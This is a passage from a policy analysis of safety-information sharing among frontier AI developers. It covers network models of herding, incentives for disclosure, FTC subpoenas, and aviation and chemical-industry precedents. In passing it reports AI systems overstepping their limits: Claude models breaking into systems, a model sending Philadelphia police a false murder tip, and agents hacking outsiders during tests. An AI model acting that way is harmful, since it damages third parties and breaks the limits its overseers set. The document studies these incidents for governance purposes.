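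A sparse network therefore helps when researchers are few, data is scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Frontier developers are few, but how much data they have depends on the question. A company can test a jailbreak filter against a million automated attacks, which reduces the typical error to about 0.05 points. To compare two ways of training a model not to deceive, it may have to train a large model with each, and it cannot afford to do that a thousand times. So closely linked developers are more likely to settle too early on a training method than on a filter.

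Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that withholding data is the best remedy for a shortage of data. A group can also avoid giving up on an option too early if some members are stubborn, or if it agrees in advance how much evidence it needs to reject one. Rosenstock's team examined a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight agents sometimes try the option that looks worse. The ring did better than the fully connected network when agents did this 5% of the time, and worse when they did it 35% of the time.

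For AI developers, this would mean keeping someone working on each serious method even after it falls out of favour. No company has much reason to volunteer, because it would be paying for research that would probably fail, and its competitors would share the benefit if it succeeded. Joint funding, or a government grant to a university, could keep such work going without limiting what developers tell each other.

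Rosenstock and colleagues also mention a model in which some agents only want to persuade others of their own view. In that model, more connected networks did better. A company that sells its own safety method is somewhat like these agents, and its competitors can judge its claims more easily if they also hear from others who have tried the method.

### Experiments with harder searches

Developers often have to search among thousands of combinations of training data, filters and monitoring. Researchers picture such a search as a landscape where each point is a possible solution and its height shows how good it is. A searcher who sees only nearby points climbs until every step leads down. On a rugged landscape, the searcher may end up on a low hill far from the highest peak.

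David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007, with agents that copied more successful neighbours. In the long run, agents with ties only to others nearby did better than agents in a fully connected network, which soon all copied the same good solution and stopped looking for a better one.

An experiment with people gave the opposite result. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a desert map for hidden oil over 15 rounds. They compared eight networks on maps designed to reward extended exploration. The networks that spread information faster still did better. Mason and Watts concluded that the simulated agents in earlier studies did not behave like real people.

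In a 2016 experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, groups had to find innovations that combined separately developed lines of work. Partially connected groups did better than fully connected ones, according to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026). A fully connected group tends to develop one line and so has less to combine. AI developers could face a similar problem if a good defence required two techniques and every developer worked on the same one.

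Two other experiments favour sparser networks. In Mason, Jones and Goldstone's *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Group members tended to converge on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed, and less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) studied work closer to that of AI developers. In 16 competitions, data scientists worked on difficult statistical models, and the groups whose networks spread information slowly consistently found better solutions. Participants could adopt a solution only if it was better than their own, so they could not try something worse in the hope of improving it later.

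### Copying and collaborating

These conflicting results may depend on what people do with the information they receive. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated ten networks and reproduced both findings by changing how agents learned. Well-connected networks did better when agents adopted the solution most others were using, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*. Sparser networks did better when agents copied whoever was most successful.

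In a dense network, copying the most successful member removes variety especially fast. Amodei's race to the top works somewhat like this, since competitors adopt the practices of the company that seems safest. This raises standards if that company is right, but quickly spreads its error if it is wrong.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, distinguish copying a neighbour's answer from asking for help with one's own problem. They simulated 16 agents and gave each agent one of 100 skills that let it see some solutions others overlooked. An agent that copied adopted its best neighbour's solution. An agent that collaborated kept its own solution, and its neighbours pointed out similar but better ones that it could not see alone.

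In the simulations, a line of agents did better than a fully connected group when agents only copied, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, but worse when they only collaborated, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. On complex problems, the best solution in a group that only copied was worse than the best one found by the same number of agents working alone. But copying brought the weaker members up to the level of the others. The results suggest that a well-connected group can get the benefits of both collaboration and copying by collaborating first and copying later.

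A developer that installs a competitor's filter is copying, while one that lets a competitor's specialists look for faults in its own filter is collaborating, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. The benefit of collaboration depends on the partners having different skills, so developers that hire from the same small group of researchers and use similar methods may gain less from it than Akçakır and colleagues' simulated agents did.

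Hemmatian and colleagues conclude in a July 2026 review that dense networks are better for easy problems, because good solutions spread quickly, and sparser ones are better for hard problems, because they preserve variety. Groups can also start with few ties and add more over time, which lets members explore separately before they compare results. These are reasonable tendencies, but the evidence is less consistent than the review suggests. They cite Mason and Watts in one table as support for sparse networks on complex problems, although that experiment found the opposite.

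The review also covers networks of AI agents, where moderately sparse networks have done best in recent studies. AI agents pose an additional risk because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model, which may appear to be independent reviewers but will tend to overlook the same things. If several developers used the same model to search for flaws, they could get very similar results even if they never spoke to each other.

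### Safe and unsafe conduct in a network of races

Companies can copy a competitor's level of caution as well as its technical methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 players in which each linked pair races for a prize. Each player either always takes precautions or never does, and behavior that earns more tends to spread.

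A careless player saves the cost of precautions and moves *s* times as fast, but loses everything with probability *p*. When the final prize is much larger than the other payoffs, two careful players do better than two careless ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless player who races a careful one takes the whole prize, so in a population where everyone races everyone else, careless conduct still spreads if *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless players are 1.5 times as fast, carelessness prevails at disaster probabilities between 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off taking precautions.

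Cimpeanu and colleagues then placed the players on grids where each had four or eight neighbours, which made almost no difference. But networks with a few highly connected hubs had much less unsafe conduct at almost every setting. The effect was stronger when a player's neighbours also tended to have ties with each other. These networks averaged four ties per player, the same as the four-neighbour grid, so the difference came from how the ties were distributed.

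Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected companies. Google, which competes in many AI markets, might be one of them. But the researchers' simulations are only loosely comparable to frontier AI, which has far fewer developers than the simulations have players. The players also cannot respond to a particular competitor by changing their conduct, as companies can. When the risk is low and faster development would benefit everyone, the extra caution could delay those benefits.

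In Zollman's simulations, adding a central agent to a ring of agents made the group less accurate, because the extra ties spread misleading results. A central body may therefore help spread careful conduct but do harm if it spreads early test results. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, could encourage all its members to test for a danger without recommending that they all use the same test.

### Five independent tests or one shared test

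Suppose five developers have models with the same danger, and each developer's test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five developers use the same test and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%, or 625 times as high.

The companies benefit from independent tests only if they share the results with each other. The table shows the chance that a particular developer remains unaware of the danger.

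| | Developers keep findings to themselves | Developers share findings |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent tests | 20% | 0.032% |
| One shared test | 20% | 20% |

Real tests fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose every test overlooks the same 1% of dangers, and each test misses 20% overall. The chance that all five miss a danger is then about 1%, or 32 times the figure for fully independent tests. If every test overlooks the same 10% of dangers, the chance is about 10%, and adding more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

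Five companies that pool their money can probably build a better test than any of them could alone, and they can compare their results. But a shared test that misses 5% of dangers is far worse than five independent tests, used together, that each miss 20%. Some of the money would be better spent on a second test, built by people who have not seen the first. If the two tests are independent and each misses 20% of dangers, together they miss 4%.

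An individual company may have little reason to pay for that second test. If all five companies share findings and use one test, a company that adds its own independent test reduces the risk for everyone from 20% to 4%, but pays the whole cost. If the other four already have independent tests, adding a fifth reduces the risk only from 0.16% to 0.032%, so the company may prefer to rely on theirs. The developers could avoid this by paying into a shared fund for several separate tests.

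When evaluators share their results also matters. Hemmatian and colleagues cite research in which people who saw each other's estimates gave more similar answers, became less accurate as a group and grew more confident. Evaluators could submit their results before seeing anyone else's and discuss them afterwards. This would take little extra work and let developers share everything while keeping the benefit of independent judgement.

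### Whether AI developers herd

Frontier developers have trained their models with similar alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and report results on many of the same benchmarks. British and American government testers have examined safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the testers overlook a kind of attack at one company, they will probably overlook it at the other.

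Similar behaviour does not prove herding. Suppose five developers install the same monitoring system in the same month. An outside observer could not tell whether four of them copied the first, each tested the system and found that it worked, or all five reacted to the same accident or complied with the same law.

Researchers can identify herding only if they know what each company's own evidence showed before it chose a method. A company is herding if it follows its competitors even though its own tests favoured another method. Developers rarely publish this evidence, so researchers often have to rely on timing. Imitation usually spreads gradually from the first adopters, while a shock that affects every company tends to make them change at about the same time.

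Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, applied this reasoning to what companies tell investors about AI. They collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and sorted both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

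For years, few companies followed the early adopters. Tesla disclosed two types of AI risk in February 2016, and Microsoft disclosed five in August 2018. At the end of 2022, no more than 5% of companies disclosed any of Microsoft's five. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies began to disclose many types of risk at once. When 2022 ended, 13% of companies had disclosed some kind of AI harm. Two years later the share was 46%, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had reached 57%.

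Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies responded to a common shock rather than learning from the early adopters. Companies disclosed a type of risk for the first time on 972 occasions, 94% of them in 2023 or later. Only 6% of these first disclosures came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company.

This evidence makes slow imitation of Tesla and Microsoft unlikely, but it does not exclude faster copying. For 98% of the new disclosures, other companies had already experienced an incident of the same type, so Allmendinger and colleagues could not tell how much was due to learning from competitors' incidents and how much to ChatGPT. The largest group of new disclosures, 27%, came in the first quarter of 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. By then, companies had had time to read each other's annual reports from early 2023. The wording of the disclosures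 was often general, which would have made it easy to copy.

The study also found that companies' disclosures almost never covered harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. In 98% of incidents involving these harms, companies had not disclosed the relevant type of risk. Similar incentives, rather than copying, may explain why they shared this omission. SEC rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and harms spread across the public rarely lead to a lawsuit against a particular company. Developers with the same incentives could neglect the same dangers in their safety tests even if they had no contact with each other.

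OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample, because neither was filing reports with the SEC. Risk disclosures are also written for investors, often with lawyers' help, and may contain little about how engineers choose safety methods. The 2025 exchange of tests is more direct evidence about frontier developers, though it involved only one pair of companies. OpenAI was familiar with most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, but not with some of the scenarios, which suggests the two companies' tests overlapped considerably but not completely.

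Developers could measure how often their tests miss the same faults by planting 100 known faults in a trial model and having two companies search for them separately. If each company missed 20, both would miss about four of the same faults with independent tests, and all 20 with identical tests.

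## Will companies share what is costly to reveal?

To avoid copying each other's mistakes, developers need to see the evidence behind each other's choices, including failed tests and accidents. Companies have the most reason to withhold this kind of evidence. A report of a failure can help every competitor, while the company that sends it spends staff time on it and faces embarrassment and legal risk.

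### The cost of a disclosure

Suppose six developers each find one flaw a month. A developer that reports its flaw loses 4, and each of the other five gains 2. If all six report, each gains 10 from the others' reports and loses 4 from its own, for a net gain of 6. A developer that withholds its flaw while the others report theirs keeps the full 10. Withholding leaves a developer better off by 4 whatever the others do, so all six withhold and gain nothing.

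Reciprocity can change this if the others permanently stop sharing with any company they catch withholding. Suppose that each month there is an 80% chance that the exchange will continue. Membership is then worth 6 × 0.8/0.2 = 24 in future months. A company that is sure to be caught would lose 24 to save 4, so it reports. If the chance of continuing is only 40%, future months are worth 4, the same as the company saves by withholding, so the threat barely deters it.

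Competitors will often fail to catch a company that withholds information, because they can't easily distinguish it from one that found nothing. With a 25% chance of being caught, a company that stays silent loses 6 on average. It will still report a flaw if that means losing 4, but not if it means losing 10. With a 10% chance, the average loss from silence falls to 2.4, and even routine reports stop. Reciprocity therefore works best for information that does a company little harm to reveal. But some serious incidents are harder to hide because the victim can notice them, as Hugging Face could.

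A company with an unusually good safety team may lose from the exchange even if nobody cheats. If it finds three flaws a month while the others find one each, it loses 12 by reporting them all and gains 10 in return. It would do better to report only two.

### How sharing can reduce a company's own effort

Economists took up this problem after the US government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which exchange warnings about computer attacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. When one shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other.

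In the simplest version, information from the partner replaces the company's own spending. Suppose each company would spend 10 alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each cuts its spending to 6.67 and receives information equivalent to 3.33 of spending from the other. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

Sharing can also improve security. In another of the paper's examples, the probability of a breach is 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)), where *x* is the company's own spending and *y* is what it receives from its partner. If a breach costs 100, a company working alone spends 9 and faces a 10% risk. Two companies that share everything spend about 3.6 each, and the risk falls to 4.6%. They would do better to spend about 4.8 each, which would lower the risk to 2.9%. They spend less because of free riding, in which each company ignores the losses its own work would prevent at the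 other.

With a third formula, sharing slightly raises the probability of a breach, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The companies still gain because they save more on security than they lose from breaches. But the model leaves out harm to outsiders. AI developers could likewise be satisfied with an exchange that saved them money and left the public a little less safe.

Gordon and colleagues also find that companies will not share voluntarily, even though sharing has no direct cost in their model. In the simplest version, if one company stops sharing while its partner continues, the partner must raise its spending to 10 and passes on the equivalent of 5. The company that stopped then needs to spend only 5 instead of 6.67. Each company gains by keeping its partner uninformed, so the only equilibrium is for neither to share. The companies make these choices only once in the model, so they cannot reciprocate.

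Limited evidence from the period fits this prediction. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified one of the sharing centres.

### How competition can encourage sharing

A model that includes customers gives a more hopeful result. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two companies that sell competing products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing is risky because a leaked report can drive customers away. But sharing also makes customers more confident in the competitor's product, since the competitor has learned from the other company's experience. The competitor can then charge more, which lets the company that shared charge more too.

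Let *b*₁ be the sales a company loses when it raises its own price by one unit, and *b*₂ the sales it gains when its competitor does so. Suppose sharing raises demand for the competitor's product by 10 units. Under Gal-Or and Ghose's formulas, sharing raises the company's profit if it reduces demand for the company's own product by less than 10 × *b*₂/(2*b*₁) units. This limit is 2 units if *b*₂ is 40% of *b*₁, and 4 units if the products are closer substitutes and *b*₂ is 80% of *b*₁. Stronger competition makes sharing more valuable because the companies gain more from avoiding a price war.

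In this model, sharing and investment reinforce each other. When one company does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both. Larger companies have a stronger incentive to share because they spread the benefit over more sales. A company that commits first shares more than it would if both decided at once, because it knows the other will follow. Customers pay for part of this through higher prices, so competition authorities have reason to be wary.

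| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| What a partner's information does | Replaces some of the company's own spending | Makes investment cheaper and customers more confident |
| Competition | One company's breach does not affect the other's profits | The companies compete on price |
| Direct cost of sharing | None | Leaks drive customers away |
| Voluntary sharing | None | Some, and more when competition is stronger |

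The main difference is how sharing affects customers. Gal-Or and Ghose find that if one company's sharing reduces demand for the other's product, neither shares anything. Sharing also becomes less attractive if it lowers the competitor's unit cost, because the competitor can then cut prices.

Both conditions are uncertain for AI. When the public is worried about AI in general, one developer's safety work might reassure every developer's customers. A recent poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast. But a developer that reports a jailbreak is less likely to increase customers' trust in its competitors' chatbots. Safeguards can also add to the cost of each sale. A filter that checks every message, for example, costs more as usage grows, so a developer that shared a cheaper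 filter would help its competitors cut their prices. Developers therefore seem likely to free ride on everyday safety work, and more likely to share when an accident could damage confidence in the whole industry.

### What changes the balance for a particular company

How far ahead or behind a company is affects both what it reveals by sharing and what it learns. The leader's reports may reveal what its next model can do, and it may learn little in return. A company that is behind has more to learn, but losing customers over an embarrassing admission may also hurt it more.

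Legal liability can discourage companies from sending or receiving safety reports. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already matter in American negligence cases, because courts ask what precautions were reasonable. A report could therefore help a plaintiff show that the sender knew about a danger. A recipient that ignored the warning would find it harder to claim it didn't know. But a company that promptly reported a flaw and fixed it would have evidence that it took care.

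Reputation matters most when a company cannot control who reads its report. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how the security company Next Generation Software Services cut ties in 2003 with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, because it believed CERT had passed details of vulnerabilities to potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and published the details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software.

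Bad news tends to hurt a company more when it has investors. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) pointed out that a company about to sell shares to the public has to disclose investigations of that size in its filing. Once listed, it also has to disclose any cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, according to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. But the study of corporate filings discussed earlier suggests that companies often don't disclose risks even after an incident.

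Dependence on a partner could either help or hinder information sharing. Some developers rely on a competitor for computing power. They may tell that partner about a problem early, since the partner could be affected and could cut off their access. If the partner also owns shares in the developer, it has a reason to keep the news from spreading further.

Who is at fault probably matters even more, because a developer looks vigilant when it reports an attacker but careless when it reports that its own safeguard failed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) noted that OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious users, including the number of accounts it has banned, but found no information on a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents.

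### Sharing information about distillation

When outsiders copy models through distillation, all the developers stand to lose customers. By February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies of copying their models this way. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that on 6 April the two companies and Google announced they would exchange information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum. FDD, a national security research institute in Washington, also noted that many leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) called the collaboration unusual, citing a Bloomberg report that the three were sharing information to detect these attempts.

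In the earlier example, the sender might lose 1 instead of 4 if the warning is about someone copying models. If competitors then block the same accounts, the sender might also gain 2, since a cheap imitation of any leading model can take customers from every leading developer. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the sender would share the warning even if it expected nothing in return.

The companies have not said how many warnings they exchanged or how many accounts they blocked as a result. Useful warnings could include the network an account used, its pattern of behaviour, and coded fingerprints of its prompts, which let companies find matches without reading each other's customer data. FDD expected legal caution to limit the exchange, because companies might have to share a lot of user data or price-related information.

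Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, later gave some support to that prediction. In testimony that Just Security quoted in August, he said antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security's claim that American companies were not collaborating to stop distillation is compatible with the April reports if the companies were exchanging some signs of an attack but not planning a joint response.

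Legal fears were probably a real obstacle, but the people describing them also wanted the law changed. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from more legal protection, and the article was written by people who had helped develop a bill to provide it. The article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

### The FTC's demands

Developers' own accidents are a harder case. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed other incidents besides the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Claude models. OpenAI said its models had unexpectedly interacted with several government websites without compromising them, and Anthropic said one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

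The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. About two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath. One issue is whether the companies took reasonable precautions. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that other companies would also receive demands.

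The FTC has not said that the disclosures prompted its demands. Its investigation began in the summer, and at the start of October it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Supporters of accountability can point out that these incidents harmed outsiders, and that reporting an accident does not undo the harm. Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's AI task force, rejected the idea that companies can blame an autonomous system. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests end up hacking someone. If disclosure protected companies from investigation, a company could be careless and then avoid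 the consequences by confessing.

Companies have also been slow to report. Anthropic took more than two months to tell the Philadelphia police that the murder tip was false, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. On 10 October, days after Anthropic made this public, the task force told developers to report such incidents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences. Victims can't repair their systems or correct false records until someone tells them what happened.

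The opposing worry is that companies will learn to disclose less. CNA explained in September that no general federal law required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. A company that investigated thoroughly and published its findings could therefore give regulators more to use against it than one that didn't investigate. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues more generally that developers hesitate to disclose information that increases their legal exposure.

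Companies can have reason to disclose incidents despite penalties if silence would cost them more. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company 10 on average. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone else will reveal the incident, which would cost the company 30. Silence therefore costs 6 on average, so the company hides the incident. Regulators could change its decision by treating prompt reports leniently enough to bring the cost of disclosure below 6. They could also double either the cost of exposure to 60 or the chance of exposure to 40%. Either change would raise the average cost of silence to 12.

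The effect of the FTC's demands will therefore depend on whether the agency treats a prompt report as a sign of care and concealment as a separate offence. It would also help if the FTC looked just as closely at companies that report nothing. Any change in how often companies report will be hard to attribute to the FTC, because the task force issued its order in the same month.

### Anonymous reports and protected channels

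Anonymity reduces the embarrassment of reporting. If it cut the cost of each report in the first example from 4 to 2, about a 6% chance of being caught withholding would be enough to keep companies sharing, instead of 17%. But with only six members, the details of an incident might easily identify the sender, and removing those details would make the report less useful. And if nobody knew who had sent what, members could not tell who was free riding. A hub could solve this last problem by recording each sender's identity and hiding it from the other members.

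A protected channel limits what others can do with a report. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026. According to Just Security, the bill would shield companies from antitrust claims when they share information about listed dangers, including distillation by Chinese companies and models that people can no longer oversee or switch off. Companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. The bill would remove much of the legal obstacle to cooperation on distillation, but it would not protect a company from a consumer protection case over its own accident.

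That would take a different kind of safe harbour (a rule that exempts companies from certain legal consequences if they meet set conditions). GovAI's September 2026 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends trying such arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Under one version, regulators could not use a promptly filed report as evidence, but they could still pursue the same conduct with evidence they found themselves. Aviation has long used protected reporting. The protection should not cover companies that lie or leave out important facts, and IAPS suggests legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

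### Mandatory minimums and membership conditions

A legal duty to report, if enforced, prevents companies from gaining an advantage by staying silent. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to METR's *frontier ai regulations*. The law also fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own safety frameworks. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million, so such a fine would deter concealment less than the risk of losing customers or being sued.

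The thresholds also leave gaps. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the industry. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its developer, which would make it riskier for developers to leave incidents unreported.

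The federal position is less clear. The task force calls reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no specified penalties or means of checking compliance. The task force is considering mandatory reporting rules and has until about 1 February 2027 to send its recommendations to the president.

A duty to report does not make companies look for problems. In Gordon and colleagues' model, companies that have to share still spend too little on security, because part of the benefit goes to others. An AI developer that had done very little testing could comply fully with a reporting law and have few problems to report. Lawmakers would need to combine a reporting duty with minimum testing requirements.

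The Frontier Model Forum could set similar conditions by requiring each member to submit results from an agreed set of tests every quarter, even if it found nothing, and to let an outside auditor compare its internal incident log with what it had shared. If the chance of being caught withholding information rose from 10% to 50% with audits, companies in the first example would be willing to report flaws that cost up to 12 to reveal, instead of 2.4. Expelling a member for breaking the rules would leave that member's customers less safe, so the Forum might start by delaying the member's access to less urgent reports.

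Members could also pay for useful reports. If each of the five recipients paid 0.8 for a report worth 2, the sender would recover its cost of 4 and each recipient would still gain 1.2. The company that found three flaws a month would then have no reason to hold one back. The price would have to depend on how useful recipients found the report, or members would earn money by sending trivial ones.

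## What happened when other industries shared safety information

Airlines, chemical companies, nuclear operators and computer security teams have all tried arrangements like the ones AI developers are now considering. Chris Lehane of OpenAI cited airlines as a precedent when he confirmed his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum cites both aviation and nuclear energy. Those are the two most favorable comparisons, but the Forum's agreement has at least as much in common with the chemical industry's safety code and cybersecurity exchanges, whose records are more mixed.

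### How airlines pooled what they knew

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and in 1997 government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). AeroSafety World (2007) describes CAST's methods in an article by a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analyst who took part. Manufacturers, airlines, unions and government agencies each sent officials senior enough to commit their organisations to action. Members could share sensitive data only if its owner agreed.

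CAST studied one type of accident at a time, starting with crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. An analysis team reconstructed the sequence of events in each accident from ten detailed reports by official investigators in several countries, then proposed 106 remedies. Another team assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable and quick enough to carry out. Similar studies proposed 192 remedies for landing accidents and 292 for loss of control in flight. CAST reduced the full list to 65 projects, and its members had completed 40 of them by October 2007.

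Much of the later information came from airline staff. In the late 1990s the FAA began setting up voluntary programmes through which pilots, mechanics, controllers and others can report errors without punishment, though it still acts against reckless conduct. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017 and reported it. Investigators learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew could see only the taxiway lights. The investigators dealt with the hazard before it could mislead another crew.

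A database begun around 2008 pools these voluntary reports with other safety data from operators that account for 99% of American commercial airline operations. The data showed, for example, that alarms meant to warn pilots of nearby terrain often went off when there was no danger, and that pilots had begun to discount them. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, CAST developed two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. A single airline might have seen too few cases to find the pattern.

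### How much of the improvement came from sharing

CAST estimated that its work had reduced the risk of fatal accidents by 73% by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year. It weighted each past accident by severity and had experts judge how much each project would reduce the risk of a repeat. For example, if the record held two equally severe accidents, and a new warning device would have removed 90% of the risk of one and none of the other, the device would count as a 45% reduction. The 73% figure therefore depends partly on the judgement of the people who chose the projects.

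The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits this improvement to the projects of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), but the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Nearly every airline benefited from all of these at once, so researchers can't compare them with similar airlines that did without CAST. CAST also began after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement would probably have followed anyway. Its baseline went back to 1987, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

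Serious accidents are now so rare that accident figures provide little evidence about the effect of any single measure. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counted 65 accidents in 23 years that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. Their combined fatality risk equaled 13.9 full planeloads, or about 0.6 a year, so one crash can completely change a year's result. Cases such as the false alarms are better evidence for sharing, because analysts can trace a report to a remedy and a measured improvement.

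Airlines also had a financial reason to take part. CAST expected its plan to cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million in accident costs every year. It looked for a good return on each project before adding it to the plan. Fixes for shared flaws in AI models may often pay for themselves too. But companies that agreed to slow down would have to give up revenue, and CAST's record is of little help in predicting whether they would do so.

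### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found 15,214 reports of aircraft and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. FlightGlobal quoted NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying that the reports came from a voluntary system that the "FAA could have used any time".

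*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives a narrower count, limited to two helicopter routes from January 2018 to February 2025. Airplanes and helicopters came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, including 348 times within 500 feet. FAA rules required annual reviews of such routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for the Washington area. It also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

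The NTSB concluded that the causes of the midair collision included a helicopter route placed close to a runway approach and the FAA's failure to review the routes and the available data. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. The board wants a public database of close encounters. It also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near collision while the data are still available and there is time to act.

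American aviation had one of the most developed reporting systems of any industry, yet no one moved the route despite thousands of warnings. An AI hub could fail the same way if it collected jailbreaks and near misses but no one was responsible for finding patterns and responding to them. Someone would need the authority to demand a fix, or at least to ask each developer what it had done.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

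The chemical industry tried a code of conduct that relied mainly on peer pressure. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980, and most did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, launched the programme, called Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The association also held thousands of meetings a year, where members could exchange methods and press those that lagged behind.

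The codes specified what companies had to manage but not what results they had to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but each chose its own target. They assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

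King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

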